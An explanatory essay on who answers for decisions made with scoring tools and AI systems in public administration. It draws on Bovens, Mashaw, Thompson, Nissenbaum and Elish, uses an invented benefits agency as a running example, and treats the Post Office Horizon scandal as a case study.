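# Accountability when a decision tool is used: who answers to whom, and for what

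## What accountability means and what a decision tool changes

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question and judge that conduct, and the first party may face consequences. A minister is accountable to parliament, a surgeon to a disciplinary tribunal, and a clerk to the head of the office. Accountability is simplest when the person who must explain a decision also made it, using papers they could read.

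Many organisations now use a decision tool, meaning a score, a rule-based program or an AI system whose output enters a decision about a person or case. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the Dutch tax administration, where computers decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns that citizens submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, which a set of fraud-risk rules had selected. Different people wrote those rules and supplied the income data, and the official handling a flagged return may have done neither. Who then has to explain what, and to whom, is a question for public administration, law and moral philosophy, which use their main terms differently.

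In an invented benefits agency, a caseworker reads incoming claims and decides which ones to investigate for fraud. She answers for those choices to a team manager. The agency answers to a tribunal that hears claimants' appeals, an ombudsman who looks into complaints, and the minister in charge of benefits. Nobody there uses a score yet.

### Bovens's definition

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they possessed, and by the early twelfth century the crown governed through central audits and twice-yearly accounts. The direction has since reversed, and authorities now account to citizens. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), partly to explain how the word became so vague that in political speech it stood for almost any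 kind of good government. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes two uses of the word, as a virtue that people praise in an official and as a mechanism for holding that official to account.

Bovens's 2007 definition covers only accountability as a mechanism. In this sense, an actor is accountable to a forum when it owes that forum an explanation and a justification of its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow for the actor. Bovens breaks this into seven elements, and a relationship must have all of them to count as accountability.

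Accountability needs an actor and a forum, either of which can be a person or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office, but it must be a particular one, so a statement to the world at large does not count. The forum need not have given the actor its task. The manager assigns the caseworker her files, but the agency must also answer to the tribunal, which never appointed it. The actor must also have an obligation to answer to the forum. A statute may impose this obligation, or it may be informal, as with a press briefing after a scandal. Bovens also counts obligations that an organisation imposes on itself, such as a voluntary audit. This is a generous definition, because the organisation can usually cancel such an audit.

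The actor must also explain and justify its conduct, which is the fourth element. Supplying figures is not enough. A caseworker who reports that she opened forty investigations last month has informed her manager but has not yet justified anything. To do that, she must give her grounds for choosing one claim and passing over another. The forum must be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It must also be able to pass judgement, which can be favourable. A manager who goes through the files and approves them has held the caseworker to account as much as one who finds fault.

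Scholars disagree about the last element, possible consequences. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom, who count the possibility of a sanction as part of the concept. He argues that without it, being answerable would be no different from providing information without any commitment. The sanction does not have to be imposed. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and because forums also reward. The consequence may also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman exposes mismanagement, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency.

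Recent writing on AI keeps sanction as an element of accountability and sometimes makes it a stricter requirement. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without sanction. He also notes a narrower view, from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, that only sanctions for refusing to answer or answering badly are part of accountability. By that standard, a manager who disciplines the caseworker for hiding her reasons is holding her to account, but one who disciplines her for bad reasons she gave openly is not. Bovens's wording covers both cases, as well as a forum's power to block or amend a decision. This makes it more useful to a claimant, who mostly wants the decision put right. It remains the usual starting point. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, derives its definition from Bovens and treats the accountability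 relation as absent if any one of actor, forum, standards, process and implications is missing.

### Transparency, participation and control

Bovens distinguishes accountability from three ideas that are often mistaken for it. One is transparency, which supplies information but not necessarily a forum. If an agency publishes its criteria for opening an investigation, a tribunal or a newspaper may later use them, but publication alone does not oblige anyone to defend the criteria before others.

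Participation happens before an agency acts, whereas accountability concerns what the agency has already done. An agency that consults claimants' associations before it writes its criteria is taking advice on what to do. Consultation may make the criteria fairer and more widely accepted, but it does not require the agency to justify its past conduct or to face judgement or consequences for it.

Accountability is one form of control among several. Orders, budgets, regulations and financial incentives also direct conduct, most of them in advance. A manager who tells the caseworker to open ten investigations a week controls her without hearing any account from her. Bovens concedes that in practice it is hard to separate reviewing past conduct from directing future conduct, because people who expect questions adjust beforehand. For example, a caseworker who knows that her manager checks a sample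 of files will write better notes in all of them.

### The questions that describe a relationship

Bovens asks four questions about any particular case of accountability: to whom the actor renders account, who the actor is, which aspect of its conduct the account covers, and why the actor feels compelled to give it. The reason may be a place in a hierarchy, a contract, or a voluntary commitment. In large organisations, the actor can be hard to identify because many people contribute to each outcome, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

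The American administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw had proposed a longer list two years earlier, in *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”* (Mashaw 2005). He says that in any accountability relationship, one should be able to say who answers, to whom, about what, through what processes, by what standards and with what effects. He calls a set of answers an "accountability regime". His list omits Bovens's question about why the actor must answer, but adds processes, standards and effects, which account for much of the difference between regimes. Mashaw contrasts supervision inside a bureaucracy with review by law, and the benefits agency contains both.

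| Mashaw's question | Caseworker and manager | Agency and tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The caseworker | The agency |
| To whom? | Her manager | The tribunal, once a claimant appeals |
| About what? | Whether she followed instructions | Whether the decision respected the claimant's legal rights |
| Through what process? | Continuous supervision | A hearing on a single case |
| By what standards? | The agency's instructions | The law |
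| With what effects? | The manager can redo the decision, remove her or reorganise the work | The tribunal upholds or annuls the decision, sometimes with compensation |

Mashaw would fill one cell differently, because in his legal regime officials answer to the individuals whose rights are at stake, and the court is part of the process. Bovens treats the court as the forum. The difference matters little as long as somebody has the right to start proceedings.

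The same investigation can pass one column of the table and fail the other, because the caseworker may have followed unlawful instructions exactly. For this reason Mashaw says that the familiar complaint about "unaccountable bureaucrats" is always false. "Always" is strong, but nearly every official does answer to somebody for something, so a useful complaint has to name the forum, the conduct or the standard that is missing. Mashaw returned to the six questions in *Accountability and Institutional Design* (2006), where he argues that many disputes over accountability are really about what an institution is for.

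### Accountability and responsibility

Responsibility is a broader term than accountability, and it does not always involve a forum. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Suppose the caseworker opens an investigation into a woman who has done nothing wrong. The agency suspends payments during investigations, so she falls behind with her rent. The caseworker is causally responsible for the arrears, and so is whoever wrote the suspension rule. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Many things pass this test, including the date the rent was due, so causal responsibility doesn't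 by itself imply blame.

Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The caseworker has a duty to read a file before she acts on it, whether or not anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues add that the assignment of such duties should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available and not clash with the person's other duties. If an agency allows the caseworker four minutes per file, it cannot reasonably make her responsible for checking every entry.

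Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to an order to pay. If the caseworker carelessly reverses her car into a claimant's gate on a home visit, the agency may have to pay for the gate even if its directors did nothing wrong, because the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong.

Moral responsibility is the sense closest to praise and blame. Suppose the caseworker picked the woman's claim because she disliked the woman's surname. She acted voluntarily and knew what she was doing, so the choice was her own, a condition philosophers call attributability. The choice also fell short of the respect people owe one another, so she deserves blame. Porter and colleagues call this last step "moral accountability", which is easy to confuse with Bovens's term. The two differ because a person can deserve resentment whether or not anyone has the right to question her. Porter and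 colleagues' framework includes the actor and the occurrence, but it leaves implicit whom the actor is responsible *to*, which is central to Bovens's definition.

These senses are related but distinct. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for legal liability and for moral authorship of an outcome. They treat breach of a duty or standard as necessary but not sufficient for blame. People often confuse these senses. NHS England's guidance on investigating patient-safety incidents advises against using the word "cause" at all, because readers take it to imply blame.

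A person can therefore be accountable without being to blame. The legal philosopher Antony Duff gives an example in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). You come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You may fairly demand an explanation, and you could criticise me if I shrugged and walked away. If I explain that I swerved to avoid a small boy, or that my well-maintained steering suddenly failed, I have answered for the damage and am not to blame. If I had been unconscious from an unforeseeable fit, I would instead be denying that I had acted at all.

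Some statutes have the same structure. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper has a case to answer once the prosecution proves that she sold unsafe food, and she escapes conviction if she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions. The caseworker is in a similar position when her manager asks about the woman with the rent arrears. If two employers had reported conflicting wages for the same month, the caseworker can say so, and that explanation clears her. Duff holds, though, that having to answer creates a presumption of blame, which the person answering has to rebut.

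Someone can also be to blame for something without being accountable for it. Suppose the agency's rules let each caseworker decide the order of her work, with no duty to give reasons to anyone, and one caseworker pushes a neighbour's file to the bottom of the pile out of spite. She is to blame for the delay, but neither the manager nor the tribunal has any right to ask about it. Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, allows for such cases. For him, the basic kind of responsibility is an ability to give one's true reasons to anybody who cares to listen, and a person can have that ability without owing anyone those reasons. He observes that people now often reserve the word "accountable" for the further situation in which someone has a right to hear them. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, takes responsibility to be always *to* someone, if only to one's own conscience,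 and he could reply that the neighbour has a right to demand an answer. That may be so, but the neighbour does not know what happened, and no institution will ask on her behalf.

### The agency buys a score

Now the agency buys software that compares each new claim with past cases of fraud and gives it a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. Claims that score 70 or more appear on the caseworker's screen, and she still formally decides whether to investigate.

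*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how the Dutch student grants office handed its decisions over to a computer. At first, officials decided case by case. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally assessing each application, but in practice they mostly accepted or rejected what a computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

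Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to the designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the statute into algorithms and had to settle what its vague terms meant. An administrative court later rejected the way these staff had programmed the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis asked to whom such people answer for these choices. Their evidence came from two Dutch organisations, the grants office and the one that collects traffic fines, and they limited their claim to large offices that process thousands of cases under detailed rules. Later research reviewed by Zouridis and colleagues suggests that front-line staff can keep some discretion hidden. The closest real parallel to the invented agency is Dutch child benefit, which Zouridis and colleagues studied themselves. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of applications, and civil servants decided the rest, some because of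 a fraud-risk tag and others because of foreign elements or missing data.

The invented agency's purchase of the tool brings in several new parties. The supplier designed the score and sells it. EU law calls the supplier the provider and the agency, which uses the tool in its own decisions, the deployer. The tax authority is the data source and sends the income records that the software uses to calculate the score. Someone also set the cut-off at 70, perhaps the agency's director, a project team, or an engineer at the supplier who left a default in place. The manager, tribunal, ombudsman and minister all remain, as does the claimant, who is the person affected.

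Mashaw traced public alarm about contractors to a suspicion that work in private hands escapes the political and legal scrutiny that normally surrounds public power. A purchased score raises that worry in a small way, since the caseworker, a public official, still signs. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, adds that many troubling outcomes arise when a system works exactly as its designers intended. They follow from earlier choices of objective, data and trade-off, which an official who approves the output may never see. For the agency, the new questions include these:

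- When the manager asks the caseworker why she opened an investigation, must she explain the score, or only what she did with it?
- Who has to justify the cut-off, and does the standard lie in law, in accuracy or in the cost of staff time?
- Does the supplier answer to anyone besides its customer, and can the tribunal put questions to it?
- If an income record is wrong, does the tax authority answer for the error, or the agency that relied on it?
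- Who answers for the choice of past cases that the software treats as fraud?
- How does a claimant demand an explanation of a score that she does not know exists?
- What can happen to each of these parties if its explanation fails?
- If the caseworker follows a bad score in good faith, is she less to blame because somebody else designed it?

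## Who must answer: the accountable party among many contributors

When many people contribute to an outcome, a forum has to decide whom to question. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem gets worse over time. Bovens points out that people join a committee, adopt its habits, add rules of their own, and often leave before anyone notices that those rules work badly. He calls the result an "interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

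The tax authority records one month of a claimant's wages twice, so the benefits agency's software gives her claim a score of 78, above the cut-off of 70. The caseworker opens an investigation after four minutes with the file. The agency suspends her payments, and she falls behind with her rent. Many people contributed to her arrears: the engineers who built the score, the project team that set the cut-off, the official who handled the wage record, the lawyers who wrote the suspension rule and the caseworker. None of them intended the arrears, and most have never seen the claimant's name.

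### Thompson's case for personal responsibility

People often hold the person at the top responsible, as when a minister takes the blame in parliament. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. The minister has probably never heard of the cut-off, so blaming her is unfair. It also achieves little, because nobody finds out who chose 70 or why.

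Another response is to hold everybody responsible, or only the agency as a body. Thompson objects that all the members are then equally blameworthy or equally excused, whatever each did. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later book on political ethics, lists the ordinary distinctions that Thompson wants to keep. People who fought a policy are less responsible for it than people who pushed it, and people with more knowledge, access or resources are more responsible than people with less. If an analyst on the project team had warned in writing that the wage records contained duplicates, a verdict on "the agency" would not distinguish her from the colleague who ignored the warning.

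Thompson does not object to fining or condemning an organisation, but he rejects holding *only* the organisation responsible, since individual members will bear many of the consequences anyway and individual officials will have to make the changes.

Thompson proposes personal responsibility instead. An official is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions were a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Dobel quotes Thompson as calling the causal test "deliberately weak". A person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without what she did or failed to do. Everyone in the claimant's case passes this test, so it identifies the people to question but does not rank them. To rank them, one has to ask what each person's position required. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive who contributed less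 to a spill than the workers on the rig. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, they may still count among the spill's most important causes.

The weak test needs adjusting for cases where someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose a second caseworker checks every file and would have opened the same investigation. The first can then say that it would have happened anyway, a common excuse in offices because staff are often interchangeable. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient act present, the outcome would not have happened without it. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. It may be unclear who caused "the arrears", but "connecting the wage data without checking it for duplicates" was probably done by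 one or two people.

Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive is accountable for a subordinate's mistake, even if she did not foresee that specific one, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, a director who allows caseworkers four minutes per file should expect them to follow the tool's score, because they have no time to do anything else.

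Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Such an official is still responsible, but only for choosing badly among the options realistically open. The caseworker could not have spent an hour on the file. But if the software let her mark a claim for closer checking, somebody may fairly ask why she did not.

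Because this kind of responsibility attaches to a person, it also continues after that person leaves the job. Dobel reports Thompson's example of Abraham Beame, who became mayor of New York shortly before the city's fiscal crisis of the 1970s. Thompson gives Beame a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, but does not blame him for the measures he had to take as mayor. By the same reasoning, the leader of the agency's project team remains answerable for the cut-off after being promoted to another ministry. This is a moral claim, and in practice few forums can summon someone who has left.

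Thompson concedes that his approach cannot fully account for a large failure, where the harm can exceed the sum of all the faults that anyone can trace to individuals. He proposes making named people responsible in advance for monitoring how the organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes. If they neglect this duty, a forum will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. He admits the irony that this adds more people to those already involved. The overseers must also be both independent and well informed, which is hard to combine because much of what they need to know comes from friendly colleagues inside the organisation.

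A forum that looks only at structures, on the other hand, learns too little to repair them. Thompson's example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately named no culprits. In its report, the commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and information that "was not shared", so a reader could not tell which office to redesign. He would advise the agency to find out who connected the untested wage data and then put someone in charge of testing it. That protects the next claimant, but the one with the arrears still needs somebody to answer now.

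### Four strategies for a forum

Bovens sets out four strategies for a forum facing many possible actors: corporate, hierarchical, collective and individual. Under the corporate strategy, the forum treats the organisation as a single actor. The tribunal already does this. If a decision was unlawful, the agency must put it right, whoever made the mistake. The claimant gets her money without having to identify who was at fault, which she could hardly do from outside the agency. But taxpayers, who did nothing wrong, bear the cost, while the person who ignored the warning about duplicates may never hear of the ruling. Criminal law seldom allows this strategy against the state. When Bovens surveyed European countries in 2007, only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government.

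Under the hierarchical strategy, the forum questions the head of the organisation, who questions the next level down. The minister answers to parliament, the director to the minister, the manager to the director and the caseworker to the manager, so everyone in the middle is both actor and forum. The forum always knows where to start, and each superior has the authority to demand an explanation from the level below. But the strategy is unfair to a director who took office last month and inherited the cut-off, and it lets staff below her avoid questions, at least from outsiders. A purchased tool breaks the chain because the supplier is not the director's subordinate, and she can demand from it only what the contract or the law allows.

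The collective strategy lets the forum hold any member of an organisation accountable for what the whole organisation did. This is quick and usually unjust. Bovens illustrates the injustice with the fraud cases at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where it matters whether someone was the director who ordered the secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them, or a statistician who only processed data. An ombudsman who made the agency's receptionist answer for the score would make the same mistake. Bovens thinks the strategy suits small bodies that decide together, such as cabinets. It might also suit a three-person project team that agreed on the cut-off at a meeting, since any of the three could explain it.

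Bovens considers the individual strategy the most morally adequate. Each person answers for their own contribution, as a doctor does before a disciplinary tribunal. This is hard in practice because the forum has to reconstruct who did what, and a decision tool leaves better evidence of some contributions than of others. The agency's system records the caseworker's click with her name and the time, but the choice of 70 may survive only as a number in a settings file. A forum in a hurry will find the caseworker first and may then stop looking, although she had less influence on the result than whoever chose the number.

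A forum can use different strategies at different stages. Bovens notes that the moral objections to the hierarchical and collective strategies are strongest at the stage of judgement and sanction. This suggests that the claimant's case should begin with the agency as a body, which can pay her, and then go down the hierarchy to collect explanations. Punishment, if any is due, should wait until somebody has established what each person contributed.

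### What computing adds

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that hand important work to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning. Nissenbaum started from the idea that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through faulty action, and is accountable if they step forward to answer for it. Each barrier obstructs one part of this account.

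The first barrier to accountability, known as "many hands", is that so many people contribute to a tool that it is hard to tell what caused a harm. Companies develop software in teams, and no one person makes all the decisions. They add modules from other companies, connect the result to further systems and run it on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning involves still more people. Someone turns a vague aim such as "find fraud" into a prediction task, someone else chooses the data, and others select a model, judge whether it is good enough and monitor it in use. Cooper and colleagues add that developers now often start from a large general-purpose model trained by another company, and that model already has many contributors. They still regard tracing a harm through all these contributors as a technical problem that people can solve.

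Calling errors "bugs" obscures who is at fault, because programmers have long presented bugs as a natural hazard of large systems for which nobody in particular is to blame. Nissenbaum's co-authors note that better testing tools can weaken this excuse, since an error that was once unavoidable becomes careless. Machine learning can strengthen it, because a model that learns from data will misclassify some cases, and experts usually suspect a problem if it tests perfectly. If developers promise that a skin-cancer detector will be right 94% of the time, they can call each mistake an expected one.

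That defence is weaker than it looks when the agency makes it. Suppose the supplier reported in advance that four in ten claims scoring 70 or more would be honest. Nobody is then at fault merely because one honest claimant received a high score. But somebody decided that this many mistaken investigations were acceptable, and that the agency would suspend payments during each one. The more predictable the errors are, the more clearly that person has to explain those decisions.

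Blaming the computer hides the person who should answer. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. When the manager tells the claimant that "the system flagged you", the sentence is true but leaves out everyone who could justify the flag. Cooper and colleagues think the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" encourages the same error, because an algorithm has no moral obligations. Some organisations use a tool to obscure their responsibility, which philosophers call agency laundering, but the manager may believe she has given an explanation.

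Ownership without liability means that a software company keeps its rights in the product but disclaims responsibility for the damage it causes, typically in licence terms that the customer accepts by opening the box or clicking a button. This obstructs accountability even when everyone knows exactly who caused the harm and how, because the company has arranged not to pay for it.

### Roles in a system and the limits of what each party sees

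A forum needs a way to sort the contributors so that it can find the right actor. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, reviewed 242 articles on the accountability of algorithms, picked out 93 as central and organised them around Bovens's definition. Wieringa divides the actors into decision-makers, developers and users. Decision-makers decide to have a system and settle what it should do. At the agency, they are the director and the project team. The caseworker formally decides each case but is a user in this scheme, and the scheme does not include the claimant as an actor.

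The division helps because each group has something different to justify. Decision-makers can explain why the agency wanted a score and how many mistaken investigations it would accept. Developers can explain how the software arrives at 78, and users can explain what they did when they saw it. When the agency buys the tool, however, a group can include people from both organisations. The supplier has its own decision-makers, such as the product manager who decided that every repaid benefit in the old records should count as fraud. The agency may also have a developer, who wrote the code that imports the wage records. A forum that treats the supplier as the only developer would miss the import code, where the duplicate could have been caught.

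Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that systems are increasingly the work of several companies rather than a single organisation. These companies keep a system running together by passing data to one another, often through a service that one of them can change at any time. Each company knows the parties it deals with directly and perhaps the ones after those. The limit of that knowledge is its accountability horizon. The agency knows its supplier, but it may not know that the supplier sends the free-text part of each claim to another company's language model. The language-model company knows that it has a customer, but knows nothing about rent arrears. As a result, even an honest and cooperative party can give only a partial account.

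*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the parties in such a chain: providers of infrastructure, data and models; intermediaries that offer services such as data labelling; companies that present the finished product; and users. It counts dispersed responsibility among the harms that these chains create. Even someone with full access can find it hard to trace an error back to its source, because different inputs can lead to the same output, and one system's output may become another's training data. The paper also notes that large customers can influence their providers. A national benefits agency is more likely than a small charity to get its supplier to reveal who else is involved, particularly if it asks before signing the contract.

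In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 major developers of AI models and ran monthly web searches covering November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 when they used a stricter filter to remove those that seldom appear. Many of these organisations play several roles at once. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications, so it can be upstream of another firm in one relationship and downstream of the same firm in another.

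The map supports the claim that AI products have many organisational contributors, but a tribunal could not use it to decide who answers for a particular score, because it records that one company supplies another, not which component entered which decision. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around the large model developers, so a small vendor of fraud scores to public agencies could be missing. An agency using such a vendor would itself have to ask for a list of subcontractors and data sources.

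### Designers who decide how much the user can decide

In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019), the business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues that the firm developing an algorithm is accountable for more than the quality of its predictions. Martin holds that the algorithm affects who does what within a decision, and that the firm chooses how large a role people can play. If the design prevents individuals from taking responsibility within the decision, then in Martin's view the firm should be accountable for the ethical consequences of using the algorithm.

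Suppose the supplier's screen shows the caseworker a score and two buttons, with no reasons for the score and no way to record disagreement. She can hardly exercise judgement. On Martin's view, the supplier cannot then defend itself by saying that a human made the final decision, because it designed her role in that decision.

Suppliers can reply that the harm comes from how the score is used, and that only the deploying organisation knows that context. The company may sell the same score to a bank that uses it to choose which customers to telephone. It did not write the rule that suspends payments or set the four-minute limit. It may also have included a panel of reasons, which the agency switched off to save time.

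The reply refutes any claim that the designer answers for everything, but it is weaker against Martin's account of the division of work. Cooper and colleagues say that the producer of a component should state the limits of its appropriate use, and that whoever uses it should make sure it suits the purpose. They accept that the boundary between these duties is hard to draw, and suggest that a producer who leaves the intended use vague may share the blame. So the supplier should explain the two-button screen and whatever it told the agency about proper use. The agency should explain the time limit, the suspension rule and any feature it disabled. If the supplier advertised the product for benefit fraud, it cannot claim ignorance of the context. Statutes now give suppliers and deploying organisations some duties of this kind, but the question of who controlled a given choice arises even where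 no statute covers it.

### Work that moves while accountability stays

Buying a tool moves part of the work to another organisation, but accountability for that work may not move with it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes an interface boundary, where people start tasks and software passes work around, from an accountability boundary, where the responsibility, evidence, review and signatures are. AI systems that can call on outside services make it easy to shift the first boundary. In the paper's theory, whether the second also shifts depends on how hard it is to check the output and on whether a contract or professional rule can transfer responsibility for it to someone else.

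Clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a doctor diagnose or treat patients, is a clear example. An outside company can supply software that summarises a patient's history, suggests diagnoses and sorts messages by urgency, but checking a recommendation requires clinical judgement and knowledge of the particular patient. Professional and regulatory rules also keep the clinician and the hospital responsible for care. A hospital that buys the software must therefore still answer to the patient when she asks why she received the treatment.

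Hydari and Muzaffar also discuss a case closer to the benefits agency's, in which a company buys risk scores for its suppliers. They expect the scoring to become a purchased component, while named people and committees inside the company still decide whether to approve each supplier. The fraud score fits this pattern, except that it is harder to verify. Hydari and Muzaffar treat a score as easy to verify by comparing inputs with outputs. The agency can confirm in that way that the software used the right wage figures, but it learns whether a claim was fraudulent only by investigating, and it investigates few low-scoring claims. The agency would therefore remain accountable for a judgement whose quality it cannot easily measure.

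Hydari and Muzaffar's paper is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested its propositions. Its examples illustrate the argument but don't prove it. The theory predicts where accountability will stay under existing rules, not where it ought to be. If the agency has to answer for a score it cannot inspect, the rules could give it access to the evidence or make the supplier answer as well. Hydari and Muzaffar favour keeping the evidence and the review records with whoever must defend the result. For the agency, that means storing the inputs, the score and the software version for each case in its own files, where the tribunal can ask for them.

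### When the nearest person takes the blame

If control over a decision shifts but accountability does not, the person who must answer for the result may have had little power over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in this position absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technical system's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the system.

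Elish's historical cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power, so the operators believed it had closed. They made the accident worse by reducing the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise, and they stalled the aircraft. News reports focused on pilot error.

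Elish accepts that the operators in these cases made mistakes, but she objects that they receive a disproportionate share of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone, but also that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving, and had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver deserved some blame, but she was the only party to face a criminal charge. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

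Elish's idea is therefore most useful for comparing how much a person could control with how much she has to answer for. If the agency disciplines the caseworker for the wrongful investigation and never asks about the duplicate wages or the four minutes, she is in a moral crumple zone. She is not in one if she had enough time and the file contained a letter from the employer correcting the wages, however sophisticated the software was. Psychologists have run experiments on a separate question, whether onlookers tend to blame the human operator more than the designer.

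### The Post Office Horizon case

For more than a decade, the British Post Office made the wrong people answer for Horizon, the computer system its branches used to record sales and keep accounts. ICL, a British company owned by Fujitsu, developed Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it across the country in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who were self-employed and worked under contract, ran most of the branches.

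Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. At the end of every accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted what was there and compared the two figures. The contract made the sub-postmaster liable for losses caused by his or her own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office also demanded the money for unexplained shortfalls. Some of these shortfalls were not real, because software errors had produced a false figure. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, has described how a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled on the screen while she followed instructions from the telephone helpline.

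Sub-postmasters could not examine the system's records to find out what had gone wrong, and many remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such problems. Some used their savings or borrowed from relatives to cover the shortfalls. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance, because otherwise they could not open for business in the next period, and the Post Office then charged them with false accounting. It also prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft and fraud, and it brought most of the prosecutions itself. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and some went to prison.

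In Bovens's terms, the Post Office used the individual strategy without first finding out what each individual contributed, the step that makes it fair. It treated the gap between two figures as proof of what the sub-postmaster had done. The sub-postmaster had to explain the gap despite having the least access to the evidence. Fujitsu could see the error logs, but no sub-postmaster had a contract with Fujitsu or any right to question it.

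Both companies had information that should have stopped this. In 2010 their staff met to discuss a bug that made some branch accounts appear to balance when they did not. According to the meeting note, the problem could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures and give branches grounds to blame the system. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence it had relied on in prosecutions had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Convicted sub-postmasters learned of this advice only in 2020, during their appeals.

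A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office in the High Court. In December 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and held that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon's reliability when it prosecuted. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

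The case goes beyond those Elish describes. The operators at Three Mile Island had misread a real emergency, whereas many sub-postmasters had made no mistake, and no money was missing. The Post Office also had a motive to leave the blame with the sub-postmasters, because admitting that Horizon could be wrong would have put its past prosecutions in doubt. Distance and complexity explain why the sub-postmasters could not prove their innocence, but not why people who knew about the bugs kept quiet.

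A public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could produce errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. He found that Fujitsu and Post Office employees also knew of bugs in the version that replaced it in 2010. According to the evidence he received, at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

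By the time that volume appeared, compensation had passed £1 billion. Most of the money came from taxpayers, because the state owns the Post Office, so people who had never heard of the bugs were paying because others had known about them and said nothing. The volume covered the victims' suffering and compensation, and Williams left the detailed account of which individuals and organisations were to blame for a later volume.

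## To whom the answer is owed, and how the demand for it is blocked

Sub-postmasters had to answer to the Post Office for every shortfall, but for years nobody could make the Post Office answer for Horizon. Identifying who should answer achieves little unless some forum has the right to question them, knows what to ask and can act on a bad answer.

### Five kinds of forum

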